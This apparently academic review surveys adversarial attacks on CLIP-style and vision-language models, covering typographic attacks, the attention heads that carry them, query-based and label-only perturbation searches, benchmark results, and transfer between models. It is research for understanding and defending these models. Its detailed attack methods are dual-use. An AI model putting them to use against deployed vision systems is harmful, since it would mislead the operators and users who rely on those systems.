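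Erasing text from images shows that a trained model relies on text, but finding out what in its training caused this requires training new models. Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B, keeping everything else the same. Models trained on parrot captions, which repeat the text visible in an image, became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to classify pictures of objects. Lin and colleagues compare these models to parrots because they match words without linking them to what the words describe.

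*Less is More* tested the reverse, training with less text. Its training data had 1.1 billion pairs, and about 40% of the images contained text. The Apple researchers trained the same model on four versions of the data, with the same batch size and number of training steps.

| Training data | Image-caption pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.1 billion | 68.66% |
| Random selection | 0.7 billion | 68.18% |
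| All pairs, with text in images blurred | 1.1 billion | 68.34% |
| Only pairs whose images have no text | 0.7 billion | 70.77% |

They then tested the models on ImageNet-Atr, their set of ImageNet pictures with a wrong class name written on each. Accuracy fell 33 points, from 68.66% to 35.73%, for the model trained on all pairs, but only from 70.77% to 68.78% for the model trained without text in its images. Both models were given the same altered pictures, so neither the hidden parts of the object nor the size of the pixel change can explain much of the 33-point loss. Nearly all of it comes from what the first model had learned about text.

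Removing every image with text also removes most posters, packaging and similar images, so the filtered data differ in more than their text. The blurred version is a partial check on this because it keeps those images and blurs only the text. Blurring made the model more robust than ordinary training did, but much less robust than filtering did, possibly because text-detection software misses some words. Blurring leaves those words legible, while filtering discards the whole image if the software finds any text in it.

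Two observations by Goh and colleagues also suggest that the link between written words and their meanings comes from the training data. OpenAI had filtered CLIP's training data to be English, and the model could link words in several Latin-alphabet languages to their meanings. It also recognised scripts such as Arabic and Chinese, but the researchers found no case in which it linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. They also examined an early version of CLIP that had learned to generate captions word by word instead of matching them to images. Its features were similar, so the link does not seem to depend on CLIP's matching procedure.

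### Where in the network a word takes effect

The most detailed work on how a word reaches the final embedding uses vision transformers, the image encoders in most newer CLIP-style models. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and keeps one vector for each. It also keeps an extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches and becomes the image embedding at the end. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several heads, and an MLP block, which processes each vector separately. To update the class token, each head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the patches and the class token itself, then adds the weighted mix of their information to the class token.

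In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied OpenCLIP models ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each of a set of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, so every picture had two labels, one for the object and one for the word. At every layer they trained two linear classifiers, called probes, on the class token alone, one to predict the object and the other to predict the word.

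The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and was more than 99% accurate at the last layer in every model. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. Attention blocks consistently made word and object information easier to recover, while MLP blocks tended to make it harder. Since attention is also the only route from the patches to the class token, Hufe and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads.

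They put text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that originally had almost none, and measured how much of each head's attention went to the text. For one picture, the share is

(attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

The formula uses the class token's attention, excluding its attention to itself. A head's typographic attention score is the sum of its shares over all pictures. The text filled the bottom two rows of patches, so on a 14-by-14 grid, a head that spread its attention evenly would have a share of 2/14, or about 14%. In ViT-B, most heads did not attend disproportionately to the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. These heads were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contain them.

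Neither result proves that these heads cause the wrong answers. A probe can find information that the model never uses. The attention score has another weakness: the text was always in the same place, so a head that favours the bottom of any picture would also score highly. Hufe and colleagues therefore intervened in the heads directly. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a chosen value α and rescaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at 1:

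A^α = [α, A* · (1 − α) / ‖A*‖]

A* is the list of attention weights on the patches, and ‖A*‖ is their sum. Suppose a head's attention weights are 0.6 on the class token, 0.1 on a patch showing the object and 0.3 on a patch showing text. With α = 0.8, the patch weights must sum to 0.2, so the object's weight becomes 0.05 and the text's becomes 0.15. With α = 1, both weights are zero, and the head passes no information from the picture to the class token.

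The attack became less effective as α rose and more effective as it fell. (One figure caption has this reversed, but the equation and two later studies are consistent with the main text.) This result is much better evidence than the probes, because the picture stayed the same and only the attention of the selected heads changed. Those heads made up at most 10.1% of the total. Hufe and colleagues propose switching them off as a defence, and doing so barely affected accuracy on ordinary pictures.

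Two 2026 studies by another group confirm the main result with better ways of choosing heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, point out that attention weights show where a head takes information from, without showing what that information is. A head might attend to a text patch and pick up the colour of the paper. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), the same researchers combine the two. For a given direction in a head's output, they score each patch j by

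aⱼ(Vⱼ − F)

where aⱼ is the attention to the patch, Vⱼ is how strongly its content points in that direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. The score is high only if the head attends to the patch and the patch contributes more than average. With attention of 0.3, a patch with V = 2 scores 0.36 if the average is 0.8, and zero if the average is also 2. They compute this for many random directions, and classify a head as text-focused if patches with text score unusually high compared with the rest of the picture.

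The researchers then set α = 1 in the text-focused heads of five OpenCLIP models. On RTA-100, a set of real-world typographic attacks, this cut the share of pictures for which the models chose the written word from 31–46% to 13–23%. For ViT-H/14, one of the larger models, the share fell from 42.0% with no intervention to 27.1% with 4 heads, 15.4% with 15 and 14.0% with 24. A few heads therefore account for most of the effect, but the last nine added little, so text must also affect the prediction in some other way. Part of that influence may come through earlier heads, since the study searched only the last fifth of each network.

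### Separate features, one score

If the word and its object really had the same embedding, nobody could recover both from a picture that shows a dog and the word "cat". The probes in *Dyslexify* do recover both. A typographic attack can in fact succeed with no similarity at all between the word and the object, as a small example shows. Suppose an image embedding has just four entries, for a dog seen, a cat seen, "dog" written and "cat" written. A picture of a dog with a prominent "cat" label might be

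(0.6, 0, 0, 0.8)

The first two entries show that the object is a dog, and the last two show that the word is "cat". Suppose the text encoder gives "a photo of a dog" the embedding (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and "a photo of a cat" the embedding (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2. The image then has a similarity of 0.42 with the "dog" caption and 0.57 with the "cat" caption, so CLIP predicts "cat". In this example, a photograph of a cat is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the written word is (0, 0, 0, 1), so their cosine similarity is zero, but the attack works because both match the same caption.

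CLIP's training objective does not require an image and its caption to be very similar. Lin and colleagues measured an average similarity to captions of 0.32 for images without text and 0.34 for images with text. If an image without text and an image with text each have about that similarity to the same caption but differ in every other respect, their similarity to each other is only 0.32 × 0.34, or about 0.11.

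*CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses mirroring to distinguish visual features from textual ones, because a mirrored object is still recognizable while mirrored writing is mostly nonsense. The paper compares the embeddings of pictures from ten datasets before and after flipping them from left to right. The average cosine similarity was 0.985 without added text and 0.823 with a wrong class name on the picture. Adding the wrong name also raised the share of embedding entries that changed sign from 6.8% to 24.3%, or from about 35 to about 124 of 512 entries.

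Their method, MirrorCLIP, uses these differences to separate the features:

1. It computes the embeddings of the picture and of its mirror image.
2. It marks the entries whose sign changes as textual and the rest as visual.
3. For the text features, it keeps the textual entries as they are and replaces each visual entry with the difference between its original and mirrored values.
4. For the visual features, it takes the whole mirrored embedding and adds the original values of the visual entries.

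Step 3 keeps some information from the visual entries because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, any entry may contain both visual and textual information. To test the text features, they had CLIP identify the written word, using captions of the form "text of {label}". Accuracy rose from 39.32% with the ordinary embedding to 73.95% with the text features.

CLIP's ordinary embedding merges written words with the objects in an image. Even when the captions asked for the text, the embedding led to the right word less than half the time. In one example, a picture of eggs with the word "eraser" on it matched "text of egg" best. So objects can cause CLIP to misidentify words, as well as the reverse, and rewording the captions does not reliably separate the two.

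The probes are stronger evidence than MirrorCLIP that a single embedding keeps words and objects separate, because MirrorCLIP also uses the embedding of the mirrored picture. Even if a model merged words and objects completely, its embedding would change when the picture was mirrored, because mirroring makes the word unreadable. Wang and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier work by Materzynska and colleagues, who trained a linear projection that separates written from visual content in CLIP's features.

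However, the separation is incomplete. In the four-entry example, a linear classifier fitted to photographs without text would give no weight to the entries for written words, so no label could fool it. The linear classifier that Goh and colleagues fitted to CLIP's features was easy to fool, so at least in RN50x4, some features respond to both written words and pictured objects. Text-image invariance is therefore partial, and an attack can exploit either these shared features or captions that match both kinds of feature.

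The studies of attention heads suggest how both can be true of one network. In their label-free study, Liu and colleagues trained a separate network to break down each head's output into simpler features, and looked at which images activated each one. Some features responded to images that look alike, such as pictures of mallards. Others responded to images that shared only similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Most features in a given head tended to be of the same kind, although the researchers left intermediate heads unclassified. Unlike the multimodal neurons, these text features seem to respond more to the shapes of words than to their meaning. One explanation is that separate heads process words and objects and add their results to the same class token, where later steps can combine them. But the neurons come from a convolutional network and the heads from transformers, so confirming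 this would require studying both in one model.

These findings also apply less directly to large vision-language models, many of which have no class token and pass the patch vectors to the language model instead. In their study of random directions, Liu and colleagues therefore set the output of the text-focused heads to zero for all patches. They tested seven such models, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families, on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points, which they call substantial, but the five OpenCLIP models gained 12 to 23 points on RTA-100. The language model may still be able to recognise the letters from the information left in the patches. If so, a full explanation of its errors would have to include how it weighs the text against the rest of the picture.

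## What the attacker needs to know about the model

A gradient-based attacker needs the model's gradients, or a substitute for them, because the perturbation has to suit a particular model. A typographic attacker can succeed without any knowledge of the weights, but information about the model helps them choose an effective word.

### Levels of access

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, and black-box if not. A black-box attacker may still be able to send pictures to the model and read its answers, with each picture counting as one query. Depending on the model, the answer may be a score for every label or only the top label. The attacker may also have a surrogate model, which they can inspect and use in place of the target. An attack made on the surrogate may transfer, meaning it also works on the target.

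| What the attacker has | Gradient-based perturbation | Typographic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Computes the gradient at every step | Can look for neurons that respond to particular words |
| Scores for each label | Estimates the gradient from changes in the scores | Can compare how far different words move the scores |
| Top label only | Searches for the point where the label changes | Can try words until one works |
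| Surrogate only | Uses the surrogate's gradient and hopes for transfer | Can use the surrogate to choose a word |
| Nothing | Has no direction to follow | Writes a plausible wrong word |

White-box access is common, because many developers publish their weights. OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 when it reported finding multimodal neurons in that model. Fort needed CLIP's weights to compute his perturbations, but not to make the stickers that spelled out class names. Access to large vision-language models can be partial. If a closed assistant uses a published vision encoder, the attacker can compute gradients through the encoder but not through the language model.

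An attacker who has the model's weights needs little computation to produce a perturbation. In the ResNet-50 experiment by Wang, Ge and colleagues, ten gradient steps per picture were nearly always enough. Commercial services are harder to attack. Xu, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) that cloud vision services and biometric recognition systems often return only their final decision.

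### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can see scores can measure a slope instead of computing it. They raise one pixel value by a small amount h, query the model again, and compute the loss L from the new scores:

slope for pixel value i ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

Here eᵢ is the change that affects only value i. For a 224 by 224 colour image, one full gradient takes 150,529 queries (one for each value and one for the unchanged image). Ten steps of PGD take about 1.5 million.

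The attacker can use far fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once in a random pattern and measuring the combined effect. The attacker repeats this with q patterns, multiplies each pattern by the slope measured along it, and adds up the results. If the patterns are at right angles to each other, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is q/n on average, where n is the number of pixel values. With 200 patterns and 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is about 0.036, so a step along the estimate makes less than 4% of the progress of an equally long step along the true gradient. Even so, 200 queries are feasible, while the 150,529 needed to measure each pixel value separately usually are not.

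### Searching for the boundary when only labels are visible

A small change to an image usually leaves its top label the same, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot use it to estimate the gradient. This is possible only near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label. Label-only attacks therefore start with a large change that already produces a wrong label, and then reduce it.

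Many of them describe the change by a direction θ from the original image x. The quantity to minimise is the distance to the boundary in that direction:

D(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model mislabels x + λ·θ/‖θ‖

One common version of the search works as follows.

1. The attacker picks a starting direction. To get a particular wrong label, they can point it towards a photograph that the model already gives that label.
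2. They find the boundary by binary search, testing the midpoint between a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one and then repeating this on the half that contains the boundary. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its length.
3. They tilt the direction slightly by a random pattern u and send the picture at the old distance. If the label is still wrong, the boundary is probably closer in the tilted direction. If the label is right again, the boundary is farther away.
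4. They repeat step 3 for q patterns, add up the patterns that brought the boundary closer, and subtract the others.
5. They move the direction by that sum and return to step 2.

Step 3 reveals only whether the distance goes up or down, and not by how much. This loses less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues show that the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient of D is, on average,

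(1/n) · ((2/π)(q − 1) + 1)

For large q this is 2/π, or about 64%, of what exact slopes would give. With 200 patterns, the cosine is about 0.029 instead of 0.036. Many of the extra queries come from the binary searches and from starting with a change that is far too large.

Xu and colleagues improved the search with momentum. Their method, ARS-OPT, keeps a running record of earlier moves and estimates the gradient at a point slightly further in their overall direction. They also tested PARS-OPT, a version that uses surrogates and builds on a method introduced in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It adds the surrogates' gradients to the random patterns and queries the target to measure how useful each one is, which limits the harm from a misleading surrogate.

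Both versions attacked a CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 image encoder. Any wrong label counted as a success, provided the L2 norm of the change was below √(0.001n), which is an average change of about 8 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success after 2,000 queries | Success after 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT (2020) | none | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | none | 16.2% | 30.7% |
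| PARS-OPT | ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 65.8% |
| PARS-OPT | ConViT | 43.3% | 69.1% |
| PARS-OPT | both | 48.7% | 78.8% |

With ResNet-50 as a surrogate, 2,000 queries achieved more than 10,000 did without one. The formula above shows why. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true one. The squared cosine is 0.01, and an attacker would need about 2,400 random patterns to do as well. (How often a surrogate's perturbation works with no queries at all depends on how well attacks transfer.)

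Searching fewer directions also helps. Against Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299 by 299 images, Xu and colleagues drew their random patterns on a coarse grid of 56 by 56 points, which left 9,408 values to choose instead of 268,203. After 10,000 queries, the average L2 size of the change was 3.9, compared with 9.3 for the full-resolution search.

An attacker needs more queries to get a chosen wrong label than to get any wrong label. On Inception-v4, ARS-OPT reduced the average change to 11.7 after 8,000 queries when any wrong label would do, but only to 12.7 after 20,000 when the label was chosen. Using two surrogates lowered the average change at 2,000 queries from 65.5 to 43.9, but made almost no difference by 20,000.

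*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first step of such targeted attacks, finding any direction that leads to the chosen label. It uses an L∞ bound and considers only directions that move every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, since white-box attacks under that bound often end up with such changes. To choose a direction, the method compares the original with a photograph of the target class, then raises the values that are higher in the photograph and lowers those that are lower. On ImageNet, directions from target-class photographs led to the target label 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for photographs of other classes. The method rotates, crops and recolours the photograph to produce more candidates, and tests each with a single query. Once one works, it reverses the direction of change in ever smaller blocks of values and keeps each reversal that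 brings the boundary closer.

Within 5,000 queries, this attack produced the chosen label for 40.2% of ImageNet pictures when given one example photograph of the target class, and for 77.4% when given thirty. The best of the five earlier methods tested reached 35.5% with one photograph. However, the perturbation bound was ε = 0.2, or 51 of the 255 pixel-value steps, which is far too large to be invisible. On CIFAR-10's small images, the attack succeeded 81.0% of the time with one photograph and ε = 0.03.

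An attacker who sees only the model's output labels will probably need to send thousands of queries for each picture, and may still fail. The attacker must also be able to send images with exact pixel values, and the operator may notice thousands of nearly identical images.

### How Goh and colleagues found words that work

A typographic attack needs none of these techniques, but the highest success rates come from words that researchers searched for. Goh and colleagues found the texts for their automated test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by looking through CLIP's neurons for any that seemed sensitive to particular texts, and by trying short ImageNet class names one after another.

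| Text | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success | How they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% | neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% | class names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% | neurons |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% | neurons |

Goh and colleagues' best attack succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. Every success was targeted, meaning that the classifier gave the picture the intended label, and they excluded pictures that already had that label before they added the text. Without added text, the classifier classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly.

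An attacker can choose the word for a typographic attack by inspecting neurons, which requires the model's weights, or by trying class names, which requires only its answers. Testing 1,000 names on 100 pictures each would take 100,000 queries, more than a label-only perturbation needs. But the attacker would run these queries only once and could then write the best word on any number of pictures, whereas a perturbation found with 10,000 queries is made for one picture.

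OpenAI's remark about pen and paper is therefore true of carrying out the attack, but not of how its researchers reached a 95% success rate. An outsider could still have guessed some of the words, because the links are easy to think of. The neuron that led to "trash" also responded to "waste" and "garbage", and the one that led to "$$$" also responded to "price" and "cheap". But the search showed the researchers which guesses work, and how often.

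### Letting a model choose the text

In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) measured how much a better choice of text strengthens an attack. They tested four large vision-language models on pictures of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food, with at most 1,000 pictures from each of five datasets. They wrote the text on white strips above and below the picture, so it never covered the object. The model had to choose the right class from a list that also contained the wrong classes chosen by every attack. The list was the same whichever text was on the picture, so a harder list cannot explain why one attack did more damage than another.

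The simplest attack wrote a random wrong class from the dataset on the image. In the class-based attack, a model selected the class most similar to the true one. In the descriptive attack, a model generated both a wrong class and a sentence to make it believable. For example, the text on a picture of an old-looking car gave the wrong make and attributed the car's appearance to an old design reimagined for the modern era.

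| Text on the picture | What chose it | GPT-4V accuracy | Average accuracy, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.7% | 52.9% |
| Random wrong class | chance | 66.0% | 36.4% |
| Similar class | language model without the picture | 57.8% | 30.9% |
| Similar class | LLaVA 1.5 | 50.9% | 27.9% |
| Similar class | CLIP's image encoder | 38.9% | 25.9% |
| Class and description | language model without the picture | 58.1% | 26.8% |
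| Class and description | GPT-4V | 31.8% | 19.7% |

Qraitem and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of up to 33%, which is the average drop in percentage points for the strongest attack, from 52.9% to 19.7%. Three of the four models lost over 40 points.

Text naming a random class accounts for half of the average drop, so an attacker who knows nothing about the model can still cause a large drop. GPT-4V was an exception, losing only 6.7 points to a random class but 40.9 to the text it had recommended itself. Much of that difference came from the choice of class, because a similar class picked by CLIP's image encoder, with no description, lowered GPT-4V's score by 33.8 points.

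For GPT-4V, the description also had to suit the picture. When Qraitem and colleagues gave it a description written for another image, the effect was almost the same as with no description. The other three models did worse with an unrelated description than with the class name alone, so the additional text may have distracted them more. All four models date from 2023, and current models may have quite different rates.

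An attack is strictly "self-generated" only when a model receives its own suggestion. GPT-4V wrote the strongest descriptions and LLaVA wrote the class-based suggestions, but the other models received the same texts, so for them the writer was a surrogate. The attacker doesn't need weights or gradients in either case. Even a language model without access to the image, given only the name of the true class, chose better texts than random selection did.

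*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* studies an attacker who wants to put a different text on each picture in a set, because repeating a text would make the attack easier to spot. Matching texts to pictures by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings raised the success rate on CLIP by 21% over random assignment. Similarities computed with CLIP also helped against InstructBLIP, a large vision-language model, so the attacker did not need to query InstructBLIP to choose the texts.

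The simple formula for mixing a word and a picture suggests why the attack works better when the wrong class is similar to the true one. In the earlier example, "dog" started 0.03 ahead of "cat", and the word "cat" needed a 27% share of the mix to win. If the wrong class had started 0.10 behind and its written name had favoured it just as strongly, the word would have needed a 56% share.

Only an attacker who will accept any wrong answer has this advantage. Someone who wants a dog labelled "pizza" cannot switch to the name of a similar breed. They can still look for a better synonym, add a description, or use a model to find a place where the text looks natural in the scene.

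### What the attacker still has to know

The model has to be able to read the text. Of the four models that Qraitem and colleagues tested, MiniGPT4-2 was the worst at recognizing text, and the strongest attack lowered its accuracy by only 5.3 points. They attribute the small drop to its poor text recognition, although its accuracy was only 27.7% before the attack, which left little room for a drop. The script matters more than the exact language. Goh and colleagues found that one CLIP neuron for positive feelings responded to "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". But CLIP apparently does not understand non-Latin scripts, so an attacker who writes in Arabic or Chinese cannot count on the attack working.

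The attacker also needs a rough idea of what the user will ask. "Hound" on a picture of a retriever could mislead a model asked to name the breed, but it would probably make no difference to a model asked to count the dogs. Every wrong class in the test by Qraitem and colleagues was on the list of permitted answers, which favours the attack. The attacker does not need the exact wording of the labels, since "trash" was enough to produce "waste container".

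A gradient-based attacker often needs to know the candidate captions too, because the loss for a CLIP-style model depends on them. They can avoid this by pushing the image embedding away from its original position without using any caption, but then they can't control which wrong answer the model gives.

An attacker who cannot query the target model cannot test either kind of attack on it in advance. Testing a perturbation on a surrogate model gives some indication of whether it will work. An attacker using a written word can at least rely on many models having learned to read the same language from similar captions.

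## Whether an attack made for one model works on others

A written word fools most CLIP-style models without any adjustment, because it isn't made for a particular model. A perturbation computed on one network often fails on another, although attackers have found ways to make it transfer much better. But among commercial chat assistants from 2024 and 2025, the best ignored nearly every handwritten label in a large test, while perturbations made on public CLIP models misled several of the assistants most of the time.

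### The same handwritten labels on 111 models

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested a large number of models on the same pictures. They took 1,162 photographs, each of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. Nine people contributed, with nine different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. The set covers 660 object labels and 206 words, including traffic terms such as "no left turn". For each photograph there is also a cleaned version, in which the researchers painted over the word in the colour of the note. The note itself stays in the picture, so any loss of accuracy comes from the writing. (A third version has the words put back in a digital font.)

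Every model had to choose between two answers, the object and the written word. The CLIP-style models did this by zero-shot classification, and the large vision-language models by answering "(a)" or "(b)". Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. A wrong answer means the model chose the word, so a model that scores below 50% chose the word more often than the object.

| Model | Word painted over | Word visible | Drop in points |
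|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22% | 33.85% | 65.37 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 (trained on LAION-2B) | 98.71% | 69.16% | 29.55 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 17.82 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% | 47.12 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% | 39.07 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 14.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 8.18 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 2.67 |

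The 99 CLIP-style models lost 26 points on average. OpenAI's original CLIP models did worst at every size. Its ViT-L-14-336 got 66% of the photographs wrong, and its largest convolutional model, RN50x64, got 68% wrong. At least a third of the photographs therefore fooled both models, even though their designs are quite different.

The twelve large vision-language models varied even more. None is newer than 2025, so current assistants may have different rates. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had small losses, but the attack was weak because the words were unrelated to the objects and nobody selected them for effect. When Qraitem and colleagues let GPT-4V suggest the misleading text itself, its accuracy fell by 41 points.

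### Training data and patch size

The drop depends heavily on how much data a model was trained on. SCAM includes models trained at four scales on CommonPool, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web. Some were trained on an unfiltered sample, and others only on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14 had given a high similarity score.

| Pairs seen in training | Image encoder | Unfiltered: painted over → visible | CLIP-filtered: painted over → visible |
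|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | ViT-B-32 | 74.7% → 74.3% | 76.3% → 76.6% |
| 128 million | ViT-B-32 | 88.1% → 89.8% | 91.3% → 90.7% |
| 1 billion | ViT-B-16 | 98.0% → 88.7% | 98.5% → 71.2% |
| 13 billion | ViT-L-14 | 99.5% → 74.7% | 99.5% → 57.6% |

The two smallest scales produced models that recognise most of the objects but are unaffected by the words, presumably because they never learned to read. Models trained on a billion pairs or more recognise objects better but are much easier to mislead. The encoder also changes from row to row, but two ViT-B-16 models trained on DataComp, a filtered selection from the same pool, show the same trend with the encoder held fixed. The one trained on about a billion pairs scored 80.1% with the words visible, and the one trained on 13 billion scored 68.4%.

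Filtering with CLIP made the problem worse, tripling the loss from 9 points to 27 at a billion pairs. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter passes the weakness of OpenAI's model on to the new one. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that CLIP's scores favor parrot captions. Two other filters, which kept pairs whose captions or images resembled ImageNet classes, produced the most robust ViT-B-16 models, at 91.8% and 91.0%, compared with 39.7% for OpenAI's ViT-B-16.

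A vision transformer with smaller patches divides the picture more finely, which should help it make out letters. With the words visible, LAION-2B models scored 74.7% with patches of 32 by 32 pixels (ViT-B-32) and 69.2% with patches of 16 by 16 (ViT-B-16). With OpenAI's training data, the scores were 60.8% and 39.7%. Smaller patches did not always lower accuracy, since the biggest LAION-2B model, ViT-bigG-14, has still smaller patches than ViT-B-16 but scored slightly higher, at 70.9%. Higher input resolution did not always lower it either, and SigLIP ViT-B-16 improved from 81.4% to 85.7% when its input grew to 512 by 512 pixels. The number of parameters made no noticeable difference across the CLIP-style models.

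Patch size also accounts for much of the apparent difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks. OpenAI's transformers averaged 43.6% and its convolutional networks 35.8%, but the transformer average falls to 37.9% without ViT-B-32.

SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different training loss, did better than CLIP in most comparisons. In one comparison, where both had the same final set of training captions, the SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and the CLIP models 69.0%. Nearly all of that gap came from the large versions, where SigLIP scored 73.9% and CLIP 61.4%, while the base versions differed by about a point.

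### From the vision encoder to the chat assistant

Typographic attacks work on models other than CLIP, including GPT-4V, Google Bard, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, as Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*. They built a set of 20,000 pictures with questions about objects, colours, numbers and everyday knowledge. Printing a wrong answer on the picture lowered the tested models' performance by 42.07% on average, and more detailed prompts reduced the loss to 13.90%.

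Cheng and colleagues attributed these failures to short captions and concluded that the encoder, which LLaVA takes directly from CLIP, extracts complete information. In their examples, LLaVA could tell the object from the added word where CLIP could not. CLIP could do it too if the list of captions included options such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". Their conclusion is too strong for the single embedding that CLIP uses in classification, because captions meant to identify the text found the right word less than half the time in the MirrorCLIP experiments. It is more plausible for LLaVA, whose language model receives a separate vector for every patch.

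SCAM suggests that a LLaVA model's vulnerability depends on both its vision encoder and its language model. All the LLaVA models in it use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, which scored 33.9% on its own. An 8B LLaVA model built on Llama 3 scored 39.5%, but the 34B version scored 84.9% with the same encoder. The encoder's output must therefore contain the information needed for the right answer in most of the photographs, and the larger language model makes better use of it.

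Size alone does not fully explain which models do better. The 34B model's language model is bigger, but it also comes from a different family. Gemma 3's score fell from 58.1% at 4B to 52.0% at 12B, then rose to 81.7% at 27B. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90B parameters, scored only 71.0%.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested the encoder's role directly by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B with a CLIPA encoder, which differs from OpenAI's mainly in its training and scored 74.8% by itself. The new LLaVA scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original, although it should have improved considerably if the weakness came mostly from the encoder. It was also worse on the cleaned photographs, at 89.7% compared with 97.2%, so the new encoder may have been a bad fit. The team tried only one small language model and did not tune the training. Still, the result shows that an encoder's score is not enough to predict an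 assistant's robustness.

### Why a perturbation loses its effect on another model

How well a perturbation transfers from a surrogate depends largely on the angle between the two models' gradients. Let g be the gradient of the surrogate's loss and h the gradient of the target's loss, both with respect to the pixels. If the attacker moves the picture a short distance r along g, the target's loss rises by about

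r · ‖h‖ · cos(g, h)

If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, a step along it has a tenth of the effect of an equal step along the target's own gradient. A random direction in an image with 150,528 values typically has a cosine of 0.0026, so the surrogate's gradient is about 39 times as effective as one chosen at random.

Taking more gradient steps can make a perturbation transfer less well to other models. Wang and colleagues measured this in their benchmark by testing perturbations made for ResNet-50, with ε = 16/255, on other ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the share of pictures each network misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, and ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

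| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Random resizing and padding (DIM) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
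| Learned mix of transformations (L2T) | 99.5% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% |
| Many transformed and perturbed copies (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on every other network. The attack overfitted because each step follows the surrogate's current gradient, and later steps increasingly exploit details that no other network shares. The success rates count every misclassified picture, including any that a network would have got wrong without an attack, so the lowest rates overstate the attack's effect.

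### Making perturbations transfer better

Most remedies keep the attacker from relying too much on any single gradient. Momentum does this by carrying over part of the earlier gradients:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attacker then steps in the direction sign(mₜ₊₁). The factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. Directions that consistently raise the loss build up in m, while those that change sign from step to step cancel out.

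MEF looks for a perturbation that still works after further small changes to the picture. On a graph of the surrogate's loss, such a perturbation lies on a broad hill instead of a narrow spike. Another network's loss has hills in slightly different places, and broad hills are more likely to overlap.

Attackers can also use several surrogates at once. Suppose every network's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part common to all networks and a part peculiar to that network, with the peculiar parts at right angles to everything else. If two networks' gradients have a cosine of ρ, the average gradient of K surrogates has a cosine with the target's gradient of

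ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

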